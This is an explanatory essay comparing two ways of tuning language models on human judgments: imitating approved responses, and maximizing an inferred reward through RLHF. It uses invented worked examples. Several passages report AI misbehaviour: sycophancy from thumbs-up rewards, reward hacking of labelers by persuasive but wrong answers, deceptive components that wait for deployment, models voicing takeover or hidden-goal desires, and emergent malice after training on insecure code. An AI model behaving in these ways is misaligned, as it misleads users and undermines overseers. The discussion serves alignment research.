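# Should Aligned Models Imitate Approved Responses or Maximize an Inferred Reward?

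## The two targets and an example with five responses

Developers build a large language model, a computer program that predicts text, in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, mostly from the internet. During post-training, developers change how the model responds to users, and much of this work relies on people who read its responses and record which ones they approve of or prefer. The best-known technique of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

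A developer can use a collection of judgments to train a model to imitate or to maximize. A model that imitates responds much as it did before, but in the proportions found among the responses that people approved. To maximize, it infers a numerical score for responses from the judgments, then produces whichever response scores highest. These aims can lead to very different results, even with the same starting model and judgments.

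### A pretrained model as a distribution over responses

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write a response, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. Suppose a response has three tokens, counting the end marker, and the model gives them probabilities of .5, .4 and .9, each in light of what came before. The response as a whole then has probability .5 × .4 × .9 = .18. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁ to y_T,

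p0(y|x) = p0(y₁|x) × p0(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p0(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T−1).

The possible responses are too many to list, but their probabilities add up to 1, so a language model is a probability distribution over complete texts. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats it this way.

After pretraining alone, much of that probability lies on text that nobody would want as an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

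The base model, written p0, is the model just before developers tune it on judgments. By then, they have usually fine-tuned the pretrained model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them.

### What labelers supply

Labelers are the people whose judgments are used in training. Developers ask them to judge responses as well as write them because, as Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

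The simplest judgment is a verdict on a single response, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company concluded that this change, combined with others, may have made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree.

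Labelers do not always agree, so each response has an approval rate s(x,y), the probability that a labeler approves response y to prompt x. When a fixed test decides approval, s is always 0 or 1. For example, *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks each proof and either passes or fails it.

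Labelers can also give ratings, for instance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A developer can average the ratings into a score or turn them into verdicts by choosing a cut-off. On the scale that Lambert describes, a 3 means the response is acceptable but nothing special, and the developer has to decide whether that counts as approval.

The most common practice, however, is to collect comparisons. The slides for IBM Research's *BRAIn*, a tuning method, illustrate this with the question of whether it is legal to edit the Linux kernel. One response says no, because editing violates the licence. The other says yes, on a condition. The labeler ranks the second above the first. To get scores out of many such choices, developers generally assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which every response has a score r and

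P(labeler prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))).

If two responses have equal scores, the labeler is equally likely to choose either. If one scores 1 point higher, the labeler chooses it 73% of the time, and with a 2-point lead, 88% of the time. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model with an added output for a single number, until its scores make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Its output is the inferred reward, written r(x,y). The model can also score responses that no labeler has read, but those scores are extrapolations.

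From comparisons, we can infer how far apart two responses' scores are but not whether either response is good, because adding 10 to every score would leave every predicted choice the same. A labeler may have picked the less bad of two wrong answers. The ranking is enough for a developer who wants the highest-scoring response, but one who wants to imitate approved responses must also assume something about how scores translate into approval.

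### Conditioning on approval and maximizing reward

Suppose a developer draws responses from the base model, shows each to a labeler, and keeps those that the labeler approves. The kept responses follow a new distribution, the approval-conditioned distribution, and Bayes' rule gives its exact form:

p(y | x, approved) = p0(y|x) × s(x,y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ p0(y′|x) × s(x,y′).

The sum runs over all possible responses. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIn*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the probability of each response before any judgment. The approval rate is the likelihood, and the result is the posterior, the probability of each response given that it is good. Z(x) is the overall approval rate, the share of the base model's responses to this prompt that labelers approve. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off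 in Aligned Language Models*, likewise define an aligned distribution as the distribution over texts given a positive human judgment.

If labelers always approve or always reject a given response, the formula acts as a filter, and some papers call the result the filtered model. Rejected responses get zero probability, and approved ones keep their proportions to one another. Korbak gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse, so every text with a curse word is removed. If labelers instead approve a response one time in ten, it keeps a tenth of its weight before rescaling.

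The reward maximizer comes from a different formula. Its developer looks for the distribution q with the highest expected reward,

Σ q(y|x) × r(x,y).

This is a weighted average of the rewards, so it is largest when all the probability is on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any division of the probability among them does equally well. Korbak stresses that even if r captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal model would still give only one response. The term p0 no longer appears, so how often the base model would have produced the highest-reward response makes no difference.

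*Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good*, a 2022 post by Charlie Steiner, says that training for reward tends to remove any variation that affects the score, whereas conditioning on a rating is still meant to produce something that looks like the training distribution.

### Five responses to one prompt

To illustrate the difference, suppose the base model can give only five responses to a prompt: A is adequate, B is good, C is excellent but unusual, D is bad, and E is persuasive but wrong. True quality runs from 0 to 10. The inferred reward is the approval rate, which we assume the developer has estimated without error. All the numbers are invented.

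| Response | Base probability | Approval rate | True quality | Base × approval | Conditioned on approval | Reward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adequate | .50 | .60 | 5 | .3000 | 57.4% | 0% |
| B: good | .20 | .80 | 7 | .1600 | 30.6% | 0% |
| C: excellent but unusual | .04 | .70 | 9 | .0280 | 5.4% | 0% |
| D: bad | .25 | .10 | 2 | .0250 | 4.8% | 0% |
| E: persuasive but wrong | .01 | .95 | 0 | .0095 | 1.8% | 100% |
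| Total | 1.00 | | | .5225 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the base model produces 10,000 responses. Of these, 5,000 are A, and labelers approve 3,000 of them. They also approve 1,600 of the 2,000 Bs, 280 of the 400 Cs, 250 of the 2,500 Ds and 95 of the 100 Es. That makes 5,225 approved responses, an overall approval rate of .5225. A's share of the approved responses is 3,000 / 5,225, or 57.4%, and dividing each of the other approved counts by 5,225 gives the other shares.

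Conditioning changes the base model moderately. Bad responses fall from a quarter of the total to about a twentieth. A was two and a half times as likely as B and is now a little less than twice as likely. E's share nearly doubles, but E remains rare because it was rare in the base model. Average true quality rises from 4.76 to 5.59.

The maximizer always gives E, whose true quality is 0. Labelers nevertheless approve its response 95% of the time, compared with 65% for responses from the approval-conditioned distribution. The second figure is below 100% because one labeler may reject a response that another approved. True quality doesn't enter either calculation because both targets are based only on the labelers' judgments.

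This table favours conditioning, but changing a single cell can reverse the result. If labelers saw through E and approved it only 5% of the time, the maximizer would always give B, with a quality of 7, while conditioning's average would barely change, to 5.69. Other tables will favour maximizing even more strongly, and which target does better depends a good deal on how labelers err.

### KL divergence in both orders

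To say how far a model is from a target, or from its own starting point, researchers mostly use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ).

KL(P || Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters because the distribution named first supplies the weights, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The forward KL is KL(target || model), and the reverse KL is KL(model || target).

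Take a prompt that asks for a hot drink and has two possible responses, tea and coffee.

| Target (tea, coffee) | Model (tea, coffee) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | infinite |

When the target is evenly split and the model almost never says coffee, the forward KL is large, because half of its weight falls on coffee, where the model's probability is far too low. If the model never says coffee, the forward KL becomes infinite. The reverse KL is only 0.69, because it gives no weight to responses the model never produces. If instead the target excludes coffee and the model says it half the time, the forward KL is modest and the reverse KL is infinite. The forward KL therefore penalizes a model for missing responses the target contains,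 while the reverse KL penalizes it for producing responses the target excludes.

Lambert describes the forward order as mode covering, because it pushes the model to spread out over everything in the target, and the reverse order as mode seeking, because the model can concentrate on one well-rewarded region and put little probability on others. The divergence is zero in both orders when the model matches the target exactly, so the choice between them matters when the match is imperfect, as it always is to some degree in practice.

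KL divergence can also measure how far tuning has moved a model from p0, usually in the order KL(model || base model). In the example with five responses, the approval-conditioned distribution is 0.16 from the base model. The maximizer is 4.61 away, because it puts all its probability on a response that the base model gives 1% of the time.

Developers rarely maximize reward alone. The standard RLHF objective is the expected reward minus a penalty proportional to this divergence from the base model. The distribution that maximizes this objective is called the KL-regularized optimum. The penalty's weight is called beta. A large beta keeps the model close to the base model, and a small one, in Lambert's account, lets training optimize reward more freely. The penalty counteracts the pressure to collapse onto a few outcomes but does not remove it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse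 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes that pressure to the expected-reward objective itself and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

### Targets and procedures

The targets described so far are distributions that a developer might want, but no one can simply install such a distribution in a neural network. Korbak distinguishes modelling, which is defining the distribution that would count as desired behaviour, from inference, which is finding a way to sample from that distribution or something close to it. The network may not be able to represent the desired distribution exactly.

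Several procedures target the approval-conditioned distribution. The most direct is rejection sampling, which draws responses from the base model and discards them until one is approved. This reproduces the target exactly, but Pandey and colleagues reject it because it takes too much computation to run for every response. It would take about two draws per approved response in the invented example, and about a hundred on a prompt where labelers approve one response in a hundred. The extra computation can instead be done once, during training. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer collects approved responses and trains the model to predict them. *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* describes another procedure, in which the developer puts each text's rating at its front, trains the model on the labelled texts, and later prompts it with a high rating.

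These procedures can miss their targets. If a developer fine-tunes on only 20 approved responses from the example, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them is C, the best response. Nothing in the training data would then teach the model to give C, even though the target includes it.

Under maximization, too, the result can differ from the target, sometimes for the better. Suppose the developer draws 20 responses from the base model and reinforces the one with the highest reward. Only about 18% of such batches contain E, and in most of the others the top-scoring response is B, which is good. The weak search hides the flaw, but the target is still E, and a longer or more thorough search would find it.

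Two procedures can also pursue nearly the same target and produce different models. Kruszewski and colleagues show that, when the verdicts are fixed, rejection-sampling fine-tuning reduces the forward KL to the filtered distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reduces the reverse KL to a slightly blurred version of that distribution, and the blur vanishes as beta shrinks. They attribute the narrower range of answers from reinforcement learning to its use of the reverse KL. If they are right, a trained model's lack of variety is not by itself evidence that its developer chose a target without variety.

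### Where the targets part

The choice between the two targets raises four questions. The first is how much diversity is worth having and how much of it survives training, since conditioning keeps all five responses and the maximizer keeps only one. The second is whether imitation limits how good a model can become, since conditioning raises the share of C, the best response, only from 4% to 5.4%. The third is which target better resists overoptimization, and by how much. Overoptimization means pursuing an inferred reward so hard that the score rises while true quality falls. The maximizer's choice of E is an extreme case, but conditioning also raises E's share. The fourth is what each target does when labelers approve mediocre outputs. A is merely adequate, but labelers approve it 60% of the time, and it makes up more than half of the approval-conditioned distribution.

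## The case for imitating approved responses

In a 2022 post, Charlie Steiner prefers conditioning on ratings to RLHF for the language models of the time, for two practical reasons. First, someone who wants something specific but hard to describe can ask a varied model for several continuations and choose among them. Second, a writing tool that works like an ambitious autocorrect needs to offer several good suggestions at once. A model that always gives its top-scoring response can't support either use.

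Steiner's other reason is that a developer who conditions on a rating can ask for one that is high but that people regularly reach. The response with the highest score may get there by exploiting the labelers' biases, as E does in the invented example. Steiner expects responses with the more commonly reached rating to exploit labelers less, and compares the result to a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of a distribution instead of taking the very top.

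Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and is less excited about conditioning, grants that an imitator will not deliberately do what the demonstrator would not do, whereas a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to get reward. The approval-conditioned distribution has a weaker version of this advantage. A response that the base model never gives still has zero probability, and no response can become more than 1/Z times as likely as before, which is 1.9 times in the example. But the demonstrator here is the base model, which may do many things that a careful person would not.

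### How to train for this target

The usual method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The developer discards the rejected responses, and training then raises the probability of every token in the rest, just as pretraining does with text from the internet. Despite this simplicity, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a version of the method competitive with leading reinforcement learning algorithms.

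Developers still train models to imitate approved responses, often in combination with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for agents that act in the physical world. Its developers drew four candidate chains of reasoning for each query and filtered them, in part by having another language model reject any that were incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image. They then trained a fresh copy of their pretrained model on the roughly one million examples that remained. The candidates came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and the fresh copy later went through reinforcement learning too.

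Repeating the procedure also changes the target. If the developer samples from the newly trained model, filters again and retrains, a perfect second round gives a distribution proportional to p0 × s², and k rounds give p0 × s^k. In the invented example, E's share rises from 1.8% after one round to 3.7% after three, 19% after ten and 60% after twenty, because each round multiplies E's weight by .95 and B's by only .80. With enough rounds, imitating approved responses turns into maximizing approval. Fixed verdicts are an exception, since 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any power. Steiner concedes that conditioning on ratings still exploits the labelers to some extent, and more so as the developer asks for more extreme scores.

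Rejection sampling discards the responses labelers disliked, which in the example is 4,775 out of 10,000. Conditional training uses all the responses by attaching the judgment to the text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this during pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, with a reward model in place of human labelers. As Korbak describes the implementation, the researchers split documents into sentences or lines and scored each segment. They put a marker meaning "good" before segments whose score reached a threshold and one meaning "bad" before the rest, except for a random 1% of sentences, which they left unmarked. The model learned to predict all of this text.

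By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor prompted with the "good" marker produces exactly the approval-conditioned distribution, where s(x,y) is the probability that a response earns the marker. The threshold determines which segments count as approved, so fewer qualify if the developer raises it.

The label need not be a single word. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, used written feedback instead. They point out that a critic might give 0.8 to both a redundant but correct response and a compact one full of typos, so the two can't be told apart by score. Their model learns to predict each response from the prompt and the feedback the response received. A user can then prompt it with the praise they want the response to earn. The ideal result is again the base model's probability for each response, multiplied by the chance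 that the response would receive that feedback, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

Luo and colleagues also explain that they minimize the forward KL because this requires only a collection of responses and the reactions to them. To minimize the reverse KL, they would have to calculate the probability that a person would react to a response in a particular set of words.

The formula covers only feedback in the training data. If a user asks for a rating higher than any in that data, the target is undefined, and the response depends on how the network extrapolates. Related methods train a model to revise its response after a critique. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones.

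Steiner also expects conditional training to hurt performance, because the model has to learn what text looks like at every rating, including low ones. That is a much harder problem than producing text that scores well, and models tend to perform worse on harder problems.

### The block-stacking robot

The advantage Christiano grants to imitation depends on the imitator's ability to do what the demonstrator does. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, a wiki of technical explanations, he considers what happens when the imitator can't. He discusses a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it.

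Christiano thinks this idea survives the obvious objections. If it is unclear what it means for a person to be in the AI's situation, the person could operate the AI by remote control, so that their actions take the same form as the AI's. If a person would be bad at the task, the AI can imitate a person who has help from another AI. Predicting a person may seem a roundabout way to solve a problem, but the predictor can use a planning algorithm to work out what the person would plan. The user gets a system that "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would.

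Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Which behaviour is the best imitation?

| Robot's behaviour | Chance that robot and human do the same thing | Reverse KL | Accuracy of a judge who sees one trial |
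|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 97.5% |
| Succeeds slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 0.25% | infinite | 97.5% |
| Always succeeds slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% |

By the first two measures, the robot should always fail. The human never stacks the blocks slowly, so any chance of a slow success makes the reverse KL infinite. The human fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. The forward KL is infinite for all three robots because none of them can stack the blocks quickly. If we gave each robot the same tiny chance of a quick success to make the forward KL finite, the robot that failed the rest of the time would again have the lowest divergence.

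Christiano also says that constant failure makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the human. This is true, although by the simplest measure it only ties for hardest. If a judge sees one trial, equally likely to be the human's or the robot's, the best possible guesses are right 97.5% of the time against either of the first two robots in the table. His argument requires only that many natural definitions of a good imitation favour failure, and none of these three favours the robot that always succeeds.

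The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the human never does. Christiano concludes that imitation offers no real guarantee in such cases, because the outcome depends entirely on how a system approximates an objective it cannot meet. He says the most obvious response is to maximize after all. The AI could infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could maximize a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He calls this sensible and the only response people really understand, but he still thinks it is worth trying to repair imitation.

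### Demonstrations and approved attempts

The block-stacking problem largely disappears if labelers judge the robot's own attempts instead of demonstrating the task. Suppose the robot initially stacks the blocks slowly in 30% of its attempts and fails in the rest, and labelers approve every success and no failure. A robot that imitates only the approved attempts will always succeed, though slowly. Even if labelers mistakenly approve one failure in twenty, slow successes make up about 90% of the approved attempts. The robot can match this target because it made every approved attempt itself.

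Language models can run into the same difficulty. A person with a calculator can write down the product of two long numbers immediately, but a model may get such products right only if it writes out each step. Training the model on the person's answers teaches it to state a product immediately, often incorrectly, while training it on its own approved answers teaches it to write out the steps.

One drawback of the change is that a robot that never succeeds gives the labelers nothing to approve. More seriously, the developer loses most of the protection that Christiano described. An honest and well-informed person would never write E, the persuasive but wrong response, so E would not appear in that person's demonstrations. But labelers who judge the model's samples approve E 95% of the time. Training on approved samples guards against the bad failures that demonstrations can cause when the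 model's abilities differ from the demonstrator's, but it gives up the protection that demonstrations offer against labelers' errors of judgment.

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes a way to get some of both. A human performs the task while trying to pass for the AI, the AI tries to pass for the human, and a third system guesses which is which. The human must always complete the task. In the block-stacking case, the human would slow down to 10 seconds, which would give the robot something useful that it could copy. The AI earns reward only for being mistaken for the human, not for the consequences of its actions.

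The scheme takes a lot of human labour, and it can teach only what the human and the AI can both do in the same way. For example, if the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl, the AI won't learn to move at all.

### Whether imitating people stays safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider a much more capable imitator of people and argue that it would probably not cause human extinction. Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

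The point about control is weaker than it looks. Perhaps no one has taken over the world because no one could, in which case history is little evidence of what a person with far greater powers would do. The point about extinction is stronger, since most people would not want extinction however powerful they became.

Most of the paper answers arguments that an imitator would become dangerous anyway. One argument, which Cohen and Hutter trace to David Krueger, is that "do X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do X as a human would". An imitator that sees people do X well might learn the simpler rule, then pursue X by means no human would use, such as seizing the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to fit all its data, and nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. A rule that people act like perfect optimizers in a few contexts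 and like people in the rest would also be more complicated than a rule that they always act like people.

This argument is convincing for a model that learns from ordinary human behaviour. It is less convincing for one that learns only from approved responses, because labelers remove many of the lazy and mistaken responses that show the author was not an optimizer. Cohen and Hutter say that nobody could assemble a dataset of purely optimal actions, since people can't recognize which actions are optimal. That seems right, but filtering could still make a dataset harder to distinguish from a purely optimal one.

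Another argument concerns a story by Gwern Branwen in which an imitator begins to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone sets it up. Even then, they say, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and human authors can describe a takeover but can't supply a working plan for one.

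Recent evidence makes it harder to dismiss the opening of Branwen's story. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding a secret goal. In the model's continuation, the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. They set this up deliberately, but they also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips. The other half of Cohen and Hutter's reply still holds if the model can't plan better than the authors it imitates.

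The third argument concerns deception. Evan Hubinger and co-authors made it in 2019, with examples from reinforcement learning, and others have extended it to imitators. Training might produce a network in which one component has its own goal. The component realizes that training will alter it if the network predicts badly, so it makes the network predict well until deployment and then acts on its goal.

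Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator doesn't need a component that represents itself as existing on Earth and persisting past the next training update, so there is little reason to expect one. They add that such a component would do nothing useful during training, because another part of the network has to work out what a human would do and the component only passes the answer along. They write that a rock could do that job, so training should gradually put the component's parameters to better use.

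Their first reply seems doubtful for language models, whose training data includes a great deal of text about how developers train and deploy such models. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) expect that models will eventually understand their own situation because this helps them predict text. The second reply avoids that problem, but Cohen and Hutter say it is not conclusive, partly because the component and the part that imitates people might share parameters. Cohen and Hutter do have some support from Hubinger and colleagues, who think deception is less likely in predictors than in models trained to satisfy human preferences. Once a model understands the world, the goal of predicting text takes very little extra information to specify, so a deceptive model with some other goal would not be much simpler.

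This conclusion is about models that imitate people. A model that imitates approved samples from another model is one step removed from imitating people, and each further round of filtering takes it further from that. The conclusion also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning with a penalty for deviating from an imitator's behavior. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty is not a reliable safeguard.

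### Predictors and agents

Steiner's preference for conditioning also reflects a view about what each method produces. On this view, RLHF trains something like an agent that acts in text rather than in the physical world. It comes to prefer some continuations and chooses words that lead to them. Conditioning trains a predictor, which learns how people write and can simulate many different agents.

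A commenter on the post objected that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning produces agents while fine-tuning on the work of capable people does not. Both methods produce a network that gives a probability to each possible next token, and a user can sample from those probabilities however they like. As a counterexample, the commenter cited text-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 series that OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated samples. It still showed mode collapse, which people had wrongly blamed on RLHF.

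Steiner replied that both networks output lists of numbers, but that it makes more sense to read the numbers as probabilities if the training used a proper scoring rule, under which a model gets its best average score by reporting the true frequencies. Suppose that 60% of approved answers to the request for a hot drink say tea and 40% say coffee. A model trained to predict these answers does best by giving tea a probability of 60%. If tea instead gets a reward of .6 and coffee .4, a model that maximizes expected reward does best by giving tea a probability of 100%, which isn't a prediction of anything.

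The targets do differ as Steiner describes, but the commenter's counterexample is about what training produces. Steiner suggested that OpenAI's procedure might have amounted to a step of reinforcement learning. The commenter saw no reason to think so, apart from a wish to save the original theory, and suspected that too much fine-tuning of any kind causes the problem. In the discussion of Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant thought that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, differed only modestly from text-davinci-002.

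Hubinger and colleagues lean towards Steiner's explanation. They think that fine-tuning on samples selected for high reward, as OpenAI did, is probably much the same as reinforcement learning. This is true of the first step. When the reward is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm raises the log-probability of each approved sample and ignores the rest, just as rejection-sampling fine-tuning does. After that, fine-tuning keeps fitting the same samples, while reinforcement learning draws new ones from the changed model. If Steiner's explanation is right, the counterexample may not count against conditional training, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the more common way to imitate approved responses, is not so different from RLHF.

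The contrast with RLHF also weakens if labelers prefer responses that seem to come from a capable, purposeful author, because conditioning on approval will then select for such authors just as RLHF does. Some defenders of conditioning accept this but argue that the predictor itself still has no goals, even when it simulates someone who does, and so would have no reason to hide its workings from researchers. Christiano has said that he doesn't find this convincing, since in both cases the model produces actions that it expects to have certain effects.

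### RLHF as a form of conditioning

RLHF may also produce predictors. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis, as Hubinger and colleagues call it, is that a model still predicts text after RLHF as the pretrained model did, but under a condition selected by the reward, such as that the author is helpful. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. If it is true, a developer can make a model safer by choosing a reward that selects a safe condition. If it is false, the model may be an agent that pursues reward, perhaps deceptively, and changing the condition might not stop it.

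They describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. First, a pretrained model has to predict people, who pursue goals, so it probably contains some machinery for working out how to reach a goal. RLHF trains the model to play only one helpful character, and it might discard everything about that character except this machinery, which would then determine the model's actions directly. Second, a prompt supplies the model's condition from outside, but after RLHF the model has to store the condition in its own parameters. A full description of the right kind of helpful character might take more space than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what will earn reward.

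Hubinger and colleagues suggest reducing the first risk by mixing pretraining into RLHF or penalizing divergence from the pretrained model, so that the model has to stay good at prediction in general.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a developer may not know which condition the model has learned. A reward of 1 for pictures with a cat and 0 for all others corresponds to a clear condition. But a reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. Imitation has the same problem when the developer trains on approved responses. A labeler may approve a response because its author knew the answer or because its author knew what the labeler wanted to hear, and a model trained on such responses could learn to imitate either kind of author.

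Marks and colleagues at Anthropic have since developed a version of this idea. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of their evidence comes from experiments on insecure code. A model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become malicious in general. The code was the same, but it suggested a malicious author only when the prompts hadn't asked for it to be insecure. Other researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

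This is good evidence that fine-tuning can work by changing which character a model simulates. It is weaker evidence about reward maximization, because the insecure-code experiment trained the model to reproduce example responses. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. They also warn that it could look better than it is if the features that survive from pretraining are easier to interpret than any that post-training creates. A commenter on *the persona selection model* thought it especially important to learn whether models will remain this character-like as developers use more computation for reinforcement learning.

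Steiner prefers conditioning only for models that generate text. For an AI that chooses actions in the world, Steiner sees problems with both methods and doubts that a variety of human-like plans would be nearly as useful as a variety of drafts. Steiner expects developers to solve many of the methods' shared problems by giving models feedback on how they should generalize, as well as on single responses. Such feedback would suit RLHF better, because a model that conditions on approval is supposed to stay faithful to the process that produced its training data, and the feedback would sometimes require it to depart from that process to do the right thing.

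## The case for maximizing an inferred reward

The argument for maximizing an inferred reward starts from the fact that people can recognize answers they could not produce. Someone who can't prove a theorem may still be able to check a proof. Researchers call this the generator-verifier gap. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper on learning from preferences, argues that if judging is easier than producing, a model that scores responses should be easier to learn than one that writes them. Researchers only suspect that the gap holds for language models in practice.

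Imitating approved responses also uses people's ability to judge, but only to reweight what the base model already does. Suppose the labelers in the invented example judged perfectly, and the percentage of the time they approved each response was ten times its true quality: 50% for A, 70% for B, 90% for C, 20% for D and 0% for E. Conditioning on approval would raise the probability of C, the excellent response, from 4% to only 7.6%, and the average quality would be 5.6. The maximizer would always give C, which has a quality of 9.

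Maximizing an inferred reward can also make better use of comparisons between responses than imitating approved ones can. If two responses are both approved, the verdicts don't show which is better, and this happens more often as models improve. When labelers approve 95% of responses, the average verdict carries only about 0.29 bits of information, while a comparison between two closely matched responses can carry up to 1 bit.

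### Inferring a score from judgments

Another way to write the Bradley-Terry model gives each response a positive strength instead of a score. A labeler then chooses i over j with probability

strength_i / (strength_i + strength_j).

If B has a strength of 8 and A has a strength of 3, labelers choose B over A 8 times in 11, or 73% of the time. The reward is the logarithm of the strength, so a ratio between two strengths becomes a difference between two rewards.

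Developers work backwards from the choices to the rewards. Suppose labelers compare A and B 100 times and choose B 73 times. For each comparison, the training loss is

−ln P(the labeler makes the choice recorded),

so a reward model does badly if it gives a low probability to choices that labelers often made. The table tries four possible gaps between the two rewards.

| r_B − r_A | Predicted chance of choosing B | Total loss over 100 comparisons |
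|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 60.9 |
| 1 | 73% | 58.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 66.7 |

If labelers choose B over A 73 times in 100, the loss is lowest when B's reward is ln(73/27), or 0.99, above A's. If they also choose E over B 83 times in 100, E's reward is ln(83/17), or 1.59, above B's. E's reward is then 2.58 above A's, so the model predicts that labelers would choose E over A 93% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. A real reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so each comparison also affects the scores of responses that nobody has written.

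For approve/reject data, the developer can use logistic regression, which assumes that

P(labeler approves y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(x,y))).

If labelers approve A in 60 of 100 trials, the best-fitting reward is ln(60/40), or 0.41. B, with 80 approvals, gets 1.39, and E, with 95, gets 2.94. The gaps between these rewards almost match those from the comparisons. To see why, suppose a labeler judges A and B independently and approves only one of them. The chance that the approved one is B is (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 73%. Lambert describes reward models that developers train in much the same way on correct and incorrect solutions to problems. Many of these models predict, at every token, how likely the solution is to end up correct.

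When the reward is inferred from verdicts, a reward of 0 means a 50% chance of approval. Comparisons don't fix a zero point, and because labelers compare responses to the same prompt, the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. So if a reward inferred from comparisons is 3 for a chemistry answer and 1 for a poem, that doesn't show that the model is better at chemistry. This doesn't affect maximization, which only requires ranking the responses to a single prompt.

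Comparisons also don't distinguish how strongly labelers prefer a response from how consistently they choose it. If all 100 labelers choose B only because A has a typo, the reward model's loss keeps falling as the reward gap between B and A grows, so no finite gap fits best.

### Training on the score

Once a developer has a reward model, the usual way to pursue its scores is a policy gradient. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. The method changes the model's parameters in the direction

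average of (r(x,y) − b(x)) × ∇ ln p(y|x),

where the average is over responses sampled from the current model. The gradient ∇ ln p(y|x) is the direction that makes response y more likely. The baseline b(x) is a reference level for the prompt, so training makes a response more likely if it beats the baseline and less likely if it falls short.

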